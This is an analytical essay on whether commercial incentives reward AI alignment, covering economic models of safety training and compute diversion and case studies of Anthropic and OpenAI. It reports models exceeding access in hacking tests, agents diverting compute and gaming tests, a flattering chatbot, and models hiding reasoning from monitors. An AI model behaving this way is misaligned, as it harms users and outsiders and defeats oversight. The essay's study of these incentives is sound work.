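A provider's training can improve safety for every deployer at once, but it may suit each business less well than the deployer's own training, which helps only that deployer. In Tsoy's model, *n* units of extra training by the provider are worth (*n* + 1)^*ρ* units of a deployer's own, with *ρ* between 0 and 1. The added 1 stands for the safety the AI model already has.

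The provider pays for training before it bargains with the deployers. By then, they have no reason to reimburse it in full, and it gets only a share of what they save. The deployers would gain if they all agreed to pay the provider for more training, but each negotiates separately.

Subscriptions reduce this problem. Under the subscription Tsoy describes, the deployer pays for inference at cost plus a fixed sum for access, rather than the usual flat fee. If the provider takes its profit through a higher token price, each unit costs the deployer more to produce, so the deployer produces less and loses customers to rivals. With five deployers, giving the provider another dollar this way costs a deployer $1.17. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, under a subscription the provider receives 50 cents of each dollar its training saves, compared with 43 cents under token pricing.

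To continue the example, suppose the provider's training costs $500 a unit and *ρ* is 0.5, so the provider's work counts as its square root. Each deployer still wants a total of 10 units.

| Arrangement | Extra training by the provider | Training added by each deployer | Total cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider does nothing extra | 0 | 9.0 | $45,000 |
| Token pricing | 3.6 | 7.9 | $41,100 |
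| Subscription | 5.3 | 7.5 | $40,100 |
| Cheapest way to reach the target | 24 | 5.0 | $37,000 |

The provider does far too little under both kinds of pricing, but the finished systems are equally safe because the deployers make up the difference. The duplicated training wastes about $3,000 to $4,000.

However, deployers often can't retrain a provider's model. If they could add nothing in this example, the finished systems would have the equivalent of only 6.0 units under token pricing and 6.3 under a subscription, while about 8.1 would be best for the industry and its customers. Underinvestment by the provider would then make products less safe as well as more expensive.

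The same distinction affects regulation. A rule requiring the provider to do 24 units of training would save money but wouldn't make the finished systems safer if deployers responded by doing less. The provider would have to do more than 99 units to raise the systems above the safety level the deployers had already chosen. A minimum standard for the finished systems would work more directly. Tsoy warns that a very strict rule of either kind could lead the provider to leave the market or deployers to stop using AI.

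Fines raise *b*, and a 50% increase in *b* would raise the deployers' target by 22%. Moving existing liability from deployers to the provider would not change the target in this model, because the provider would charge more for access. Competition between providers lowers the price of access but also leaves the target unchanged. These results assume that deployers foresee accident costs accurately, which buyers often can't do for rare failures.

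### What happens when inference gets dearer

The argument from compute predicts that companies will invest more in alignment when compute becomes more expensive. In Tsoy's model, they invest less or the same amount. Each deployer's output is *M* times

*q* = (1 − *a* − *w*) / (2 + *γ*(*N* − 1))

where *w* is the cost of inference for each unit of output and *a* is the deployer's other unavoidable costs. Both are on a scale where 1 is the most any customer would pay. If *a* + *w* rises from 0.4 to 0.5, output falls by a sixth. There are then fewer transactions in which accidents can happen, so the deployer saves less by preventing them. Its training target falls by about 9%, from 10 units to 9.1.

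The model assumes that failures use no extra compute, which leaves out the main cost in the argument from compute. Adding that cost can reverse the result. Suppose *a* is 0.2 and *w* rises from 0.2 to 0.3, a 50% increase in the price of inference. Lower sales still weaken the deployer's reason to invest, but each failure now wastes more money. The two effects cancel if wasted compute makes up 40% of the cost that training could remove. Above 40%, more expensive inference leads to more training.

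That threshold is much lower for deployers that spend little on inference. If *w* starts at 0.05 and also rises by half, sales hardly change, and wasted compute has to make up only 7% of the removable cost. In the earlier example of a 4-hour task, each failure wasted $40 of compute and $96 of a person's time, so compute was about 29% of the loss, assuming the failure caused no other losses. A rise in chip prices would make a deployer with those failures train slightly less if inference was already a major expense and slightly more if inference was a minor expense. Either way, a 50% increase in the price of compute would change its target by only a few per cent.

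Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and studies only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. The model therefore somewhat supports the view that markets reward everyday safety, but it can't show that they reward the safety needed to prevent a disaster.

### Agents that divert compute

Pinter's model, in which an AI agent divides a firm's compute between useful work and an unauthorised task, does include a disaster. The more compute agents across the economy divert, the likelier an event that destroys part of everyone's income. If the profit from one more unit of useful compute is fixed at *r*, the amount an agent diverts is

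*b* = *ψ*/(*mr*) − *b*₀

As before, *ψ* and *b*₀ set how attractive diversion is, and *m* is the share of profit that people expect to keep. With *ψ* = 2, *b*₀ = 1 and *m* = 1, the agent diverts 1 unit when *r* is 1, but only 0.6 when *r* rises to 1.25. If the risk of disaster then lowers *m* to 0.8, it diverts 1 unit again.

Pinter calls the rise in *r* "price discipline". Diversion makes useful compute scarcer and lowers wages, so each remaining unit earns more. With the values in Pinter's main illustration, halving the useful compute would raise *r* by 59% if wages stayed the same and by 74% once they adjusted.

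The fall in *m* counteracts price discipline, and no firm has much reason to prevent it. In an economy of 10,000 identical firms, one that stops its own agents from diverting compute removes only a ten-thousandth of the common risk. It pays the full cost of better control, while almost all the added safety goes to the other firms.

Common risk can also make expectations self-fulfilling. When agents expect more diversion elsewhere, they expect their firms to keep less of their profits. Useful work then looks less worthwhile, so they divert more. Pinter's illustration has three outcomes in which expectations turn out to be correct. The chances of disaster and the shares of profit in the table follow from his formulas.

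| Compute diverted | Chance of a disaster | Share of profit people expect to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 18% |
| 87% | 99% | 2% |

The middle outcome is unstable, because small errors in expectations push the economy towards one of the other two. The firms, technology and agents are the same in all three outcomes, so an economy could end up in the worst one without its AI becoming any less aligned.

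Better alignment might not quickly move an economy out of the worst outcome. In the illustration, *ψ* is 0.023. At 0.020 or below, an economy that started with no diversion would continue to have none, because useful work pays better than gaming a test. But an economy already in the worst outcome would stay close to it until *ψ* fell below about 0.0167, which is 27% lower than in the illustration. A firm that improved its own agents by that much would change the common risk little unless the others did the same.

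Pinter chose these values, which include a disaster that destroys 99% of output, to show that several outcomes are possible. The table is therefore not evidence of how likely such a trap is in practice.

### When firms buy more checks or more compute

Firms can reduce diversion by paying for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that doesn't work. In Pinter's model, verification lowers *ψ*. If one firm's checks reduce it from 2 to 1.6 while *m* and *r* are both 1, its agent diverts 0.6 units instead of 1. But if every firm does the same, they all have more useful compute and want more workers, so wages rise and useful compute becomes less profitable. If that lowers *r* to 0.9, each agent diverts about 0.78 units, and nearly half of the improvement disappears.

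Each firm is too small to change wages by itself, so it ignores this effect when it decides how many checks to buy. Without common risk, firms therefore buy slightly too much verification, and people would be better off if every firm bought a little less. The loss comes from the extra diversion, not from the higher wages themselves, which go to workers.

With common risk, more verification also prevents disasters, and firms ignore that benefit too. Whether they buy too much or too little depends on which effect is larger. Pinter has a clearer result about how firms divide their spending. People are better off if firms move a little spending from AI capacity to verification, starting from the split firms would choose for themselves. The risk of disaster falls, and useful output stays about the same at first because better-controlled agents make up for the reduced compute.

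In the single-industry version of the model, firms also tend to install too much AI capacity. Each firm expects to use extra compute at today's wages and level of risk, but when all of them expand, wages rise and agents divert more. In one example, firms install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best. Expensive chips would push them towards that lower amount, so a compute shortage could make the economy safer even if no firm improved its AI's alignment.

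The benefit might last only as long as the shortage. In another example, a disaster destroys 20% of income and leaves people with less to invest, so AI capacity falls by 20% in the next period. Agents then use a larger share of the remaining capacity for useful work, and the chance of another disaster drops from 4.88% to 2.97%. As people rebuild compute, diversion and risk rise again.

Extra compute isn't always harmful. In an economy with two industries, more AI capacity for makers of electronic devices can make software relatively scarce and raise its price, which gives agents in the software industry more reason to write useful software. In some of Pinter's examples, this reduces diversion across the whole economy, so a tax on AI capacity could help in one industry and do harm in another.

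A large provider that controlled the agents of many firms would give more weight to common risk, because a disaster would hurt its own clients. But it would also consider that its clients pay lower wages when agents divert compute, which would make diversion less costly. Pinter finds that concentrating control in this way could raise or lower the amount of diversion.

### Estimates from AI models

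Nobody has measured the main quantities in this theory, so Pinter asked AI models to guess them. He collected 12 sets of answers, three from each of four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7. He asked them to imagine 10,000 software firms over one year and estimate how strongly agents are drawn to diversion, how likely a common disaster would be if they diverted 10% of compute, and how much income would survive the disaster.

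In one set of answers, Claude estimated that agents would divert 2% of compute without a common risk. It put the chance of a disaster at 1% if they diverted 10%, and expected 90% of income to survive. With these values, common risk raises diversion only from 2% to 2.011%, and the chance of a disaster is about 0.2%.

The other central estimates lead to similar conclusions. Agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of compute, and the chance of a disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Each estimate allows only one possible outcome. Common risk increases the share of compute diverted by at most 0.13 percentage points.

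The low figure for diversion was mostly an assumption, since the models supplied it. The calculation tested only whether common risk would make diversion much worse. Pinter also had to choose some values he hadn't asked the models about, including how quickly the appeal of diversion fades, and he couldn't confirm exactly which versions of the models had answered. The models may share blind spots, and they were estimating how often systems much like themselves misbehave.

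Their less optimistic answers were far more worrying. They also described 36 possible scenarios, and the chance of a disaster was about 68% in one and 83% in another. Pinter could produce an economy with three possible outcomes by combining values from within one model's ranges, but no model had suggested that combination and nobody knows how likely it is.

Pinter suggests replacing the guesses with data on how much compute agents divert and how they respond to prices and to firms' rules for rewarding them. A company could start by using its own records to measure what share of compute its agents use to pass tests without doing the work, and whether that share falls when useful work becomes more profitable.

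## What buyers and AI companies have done

If the kind of alignment that is profitable is also the kind required for safety, we would expect buyers to pay for it and AI companies to invest in it before a scandal or regulator forces them to. Surveys and sales figures give some idea of what buyers want. Anthropic's prospectus and a few public reversals by Anthropic or OpenAI are better evidence of how companies behave when safety and sales conflict.

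### What buyers say they want

Buyers say they want reliability. Futurum, a technology research firm, surveyed 820 organisations in the first half of 2026, and 55% named managing reliability and hallucinations (confident false statements) as their top challenge in adopting generative AI. These figures come from Futurum's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, which a language model wrote and no editor reviewed, so they may be wrong. Unreliability was also the most cited concern in Anthropic's study of more than 80,000 people.

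Privacy and security came close behind in Futurum's survey, at 53%. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so organisations could evidently name more than one top challenge. Even with a random sample of 820, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, so the survey can't show which challenge is more common.

The worry doesn't seem to stop many organisations from buying. In the same survey, 78% planned to spend more on AI in the next year. If that figure and the 55% who named reliability as a top challenge describe the same 820 organisations, at least 33% of them belong to both groups, because the two percentages add up to 133%.

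Organisations mostly judged their success with AI by productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). Buyers with those aims have good reason to dislike failures that waste their employees' time, but much less reason to care about harm to other people.

Surveys like these show which problems buyers notice, but not which solutions they would choose or how much they would pay for them. A law firm that worries about invented court cases could pay more for a model that invents fewer. It could also have a junior lawyer check every citation, buy a program that does the same, or not use AI for work that needs citations. Only paying for the better model rewards a provider for improving it.

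### What buyers pay for

A better test would be to follow customers after a failure. Suppose 6% of businesses that have a serious failure leave their provider within three months, compared with 4% of similar businesses that didn't have one. If the failure affected 1,000 businesses that each pay $100,000 a year, the provider has lost 20 customers because of it, and $2 million in annual revenue. Providers have the records to work this out, but there is little public data on switching.

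Sales figures give rough evidence of how much buyers value reliability. Claude had far more days of serious disruption than ChatGPT in the first quarter of 2026. Yet in April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Many businesses evidently tolerated the disruption because they liked something else about Claude. But customers notice an outage immediately and can wait or use another model for an hour. They might be much less forgiving of an agent that damages their programs without their noticing.

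Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower third quarter partly on the quality of its models. Quality here includes ability, reliability and alignment, so the slowdown can't show which of them customers found lacking.

Many complaints have been about price. Matt Rogers, who runs Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and growing, and that some open-source models were just as good. This is one executive's opinion, though it fits with spending caps such as Accenture's. A consultant also told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That would be about 13% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter, so a second-hand account isn't enough evidence for it.

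Buyers who choose a cheaper model may still care about reliability. Amazon's Ergo, for example, was cheaper per finished task than Claude Opus 5.5 when checking the work cost little. A buyer who wants the lowest total cost will pay for more reliability as long as each extra dollar spent on it saves at least a dollar elsewhere.

Some safety measures may even put customers off. A provider that keeps copies of conversations can search them for misuse, but a hospital or law firm may not want it to keep any. Mowshowitz lists problems with data retention for Claude Fable among the reasons for Anthropic's weak quarter. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic introduced a system for businesses that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. If it works well, customers will no longer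 have to choose between privacy and monitoring, and engineering will have made a safety measure easier to sell, much as cheaper classifiers did.

### Safety in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic has more reason than most companies to treat safety as a selling point. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to its brand. He described misbehaving models as an operational risk that grows as agents get access to real systems. He said this risk could expose investors to lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments or less trust from business customers, but he didn't mention wasted compute.

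Anthropic's prospectus has 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The length is weak evidence of concern, because investors can sue a company for leaving out an important risk, so lawyers prefer to include too much.

Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator. It then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. If that is right, the models harmed outsiders while trying to do what their testers had asked.

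Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to identify the four tests, all built by the same outside partner (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). At one cent per transcript, an invented price, the search would have cost about $4.8 million. That is almost certainly far more than the four tests cost in compute, so saving compute can't explain the search. Anthropic may have been worried about its reputation or legal position, or may simply have wanted to know what its models had done.

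In the filing, Anthropic also warns of behaviour that customers would struggle to see. It says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It describes its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour as "incomplete" (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*).

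Anthropic adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. This is a problem for the proposal that companies accept liability and insure themselves against it. An insurer that can pay for only part of the damage will charge for only that part, so the premium will be too low for the full risk.

Anthropic's warning about its internal use of Claude comes close to the argument from compute. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and increasingly does its research, including its safety research. Anthropic says that misaligned behaviour could undermine this work or introduce vulnerabilities into future models. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic pays for all the compute its own agents use, so it has a direct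 reason to want results it can trust. This gives it more reason to fix misbehaviour that spoils the research than a fault that leaves the research intact and shows up only after release.

Journalists called these the most extreme risk factors ever filed, but Mowshowitz thought they were too mild. In his reading, Anthropic treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice. The passage that ABC News quotes fits this description, since it begins "Concerns have been raised" and goes on to discuss what other people think. The warning is also weaker than the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan.

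This is partly because a prospectus is written to tell investors how they could lose money. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic's prospectus has little about the risks to everyone else, and he wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus for the public. Anthropic does tell investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that the models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

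### Possible motives

Compute costs are only one reason a company might take a safety measure. The table lists five motives and the behaviour that would point to each.

| Motive | Behaviour that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Compute cost | The company fixes the failures that waste the most chips, even if customers haven't complained |
| Customer demand | It fixes whatever makes customers leave or pay less |
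| Reputation | It acts after bad publicity, or to prevent it |
| Law | It acts when a rule or a likely lawsuit makes inaction expensive |
| Conviction | It accepts a loss to prevent harm that nobody would have punished |

None of the cases below isolates the effect of compute cost. To show that effect, chip prices would have to rise for a company while little else changed, and the company would then have to do more alignment work that saved compute. Anthropic paid extra for short-term access to chips in the summer of 2026, but its models, prices and competitors changed at the same time.

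### OpenAI's flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Training was part of the cause. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on signals such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it believed this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

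A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If *w* is the weight on users' ratings,

score = (1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × users' rating

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
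| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Once the weight passes a third, training rewards flattery more than honesty, even though the main signal still rewards honesty more.

OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Its tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress and couldn't block a release directly. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

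Customer demand, at least as OpenAI measured it, best explains the release. OpenAI followed its customers' immediate reactions in both training and testing, and this made the product worse for them. The case therefore counts against the idea that giving customers what they like will produce aligned AI.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and had decided by Sunday that the model wasn't meeting its expectations. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Changing the instructions was much cheaper than retraining the model, but OpenAI evidently didn't think it was enough.

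Concern for its reputation probably explains much of OpenAI's speed. The rollback followed widespread complaints that ChatGPT was supporting even delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The software developer Willison (2025) had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. OpenAI may also have acted from conviction, since its published principles for its models discouraged sycophancy and it said it was concerned about users' mental health. It gave no sign that the law or compute costs had influenced the decision. The reversal also discarded training that OpenAI had already paid for.

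Customers could correct this mistake because it was easy to see and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If one in 10,000 had complained, OpenAI would have received 50,000 complaints. A model that flattered people slightly too much, or only when they were lonely, might have stayed in use for much longer.

OpenAI then promised to let problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability block a release, even when A/B tests look good. Keeping that promise would sometimes mean holding back a model that customers like. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should catch flattery that people grow tired of, but it could miss emotional dependence, because someone who depends on a chatbot could stay satisfied with it for years.

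### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy described the safeguards the company would need for more capable models and committed it to pause if it didn't have them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitments that required it to pause even if its rivals didn't.

Competition is an obvious explanation, because a company that pauses alone risks losing customers to rivals. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too, which fits this explanation.

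Companies can still pause alone, as OpenAI did with some of its frontier training in August 2026. Anthropic may also have believed that the pledge would do little good if less careful companies kept going. If so, it would have had both a principled and a commercial reason for its decision.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) describes a plan that would combine the two. Anthropic would race to build the most capable AI it thought it could control, then pause and spend its lead over rivals on alignment research. CA23 grants that commercial success helps Anthropic influence policy, and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But CA23 considers the plan deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead would probably be less than a month. With a lead that short, Anthropic could pause for only a few weeks before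 its rivals caught up.

AI leaders often accept a sizeable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and defend building them on the grounds that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) replies that anyone who takes on that responsibility must do everything possible to change the circumstances, and that Anthropic should therefore be trying much harder to end the race it cites as its reason for taking part.

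Anthropic gave the clearest sign of conviction in a different dispute, when it refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, the same month that Anthropic changed its pause commitments, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Department of War also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute might lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts.

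A company that cared only about sales would probably have accepted the government's terms, although the refusal may have helped Anthropic with some customers and employees. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes another warning to investors, in which Anthropic said its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Safety is therefore a commercial risk for the company as well as a selling point. But the dispute is only indirect evidence about alignment work, because restricting what customers may do with a model is different from aligning it.

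Anthropic's legal structure gives it some protection from shareholders if it chooses, out of conviction, to spend money on unprofitable safety work, but doesn't require a minimum amount. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of other people its conduct affects. Anthropic gave its co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety.

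Compute costs probably make a pause less attractive. Anthropic's compute commitments will cost about $5.8 billion a month in the year after September 2026, whether or not it trains new models. It could use the chips to serve customers during a pause, but customers might not want last year's model for long. Anthropic changed its policy before this period began, so these costs can't explain that change.

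### Models that employees think are too dangerous to release

By November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models.

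Two of the problems they described count against the idea that better products will also be better aligned. More capable models are better at reward hacking, which sometimes involves getting around safety measures. The most advanced models have also hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. A customer who saw only a good answer and a plausible explanation would have no reason to complain.

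OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began during training. It added that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Some employees feared that their leaders would not go far enough and would put profit ahead of safety.

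If the employees are right, alignment now limits what these companies can sell, as some optimists predicted. But a company can also earn money from a model without releasing it, by using it for research or selling finished products built with it.

Suppose a company could earn $10 billion by releasing a model, or $7 billion by using it privately and selling the results. Making the model safe enough to release would then be worth $3 billion, so the company would turn down alignment work that cost $4 billion. Private use weakens the commercial incentive for alignment without removing the danger, because internal models can also be dangerous, as Anthropic has pointed out.

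The anonymous accounts can't show how common these views are among the companies' thousands of employees, or whether safety concerns have decided any particular release. They seem to describe conviction among the staff more than anything else. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity would make the companies themselves cautious in much the same way. Both companies have also backed industry-wide limits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised his chief scientist's proposal for such limits, and Amodei has written about slowing development at the frontier.

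A company may also hold a model back partly because the most powerful models may be too expensive to serve to millions of people while chips are short. The shortage would look like the real cause of the delay if the company released the model soon after new chips arrived, with no new safety results. Safety would be the more likely reason if the company had chips to spare and still didn't release it.
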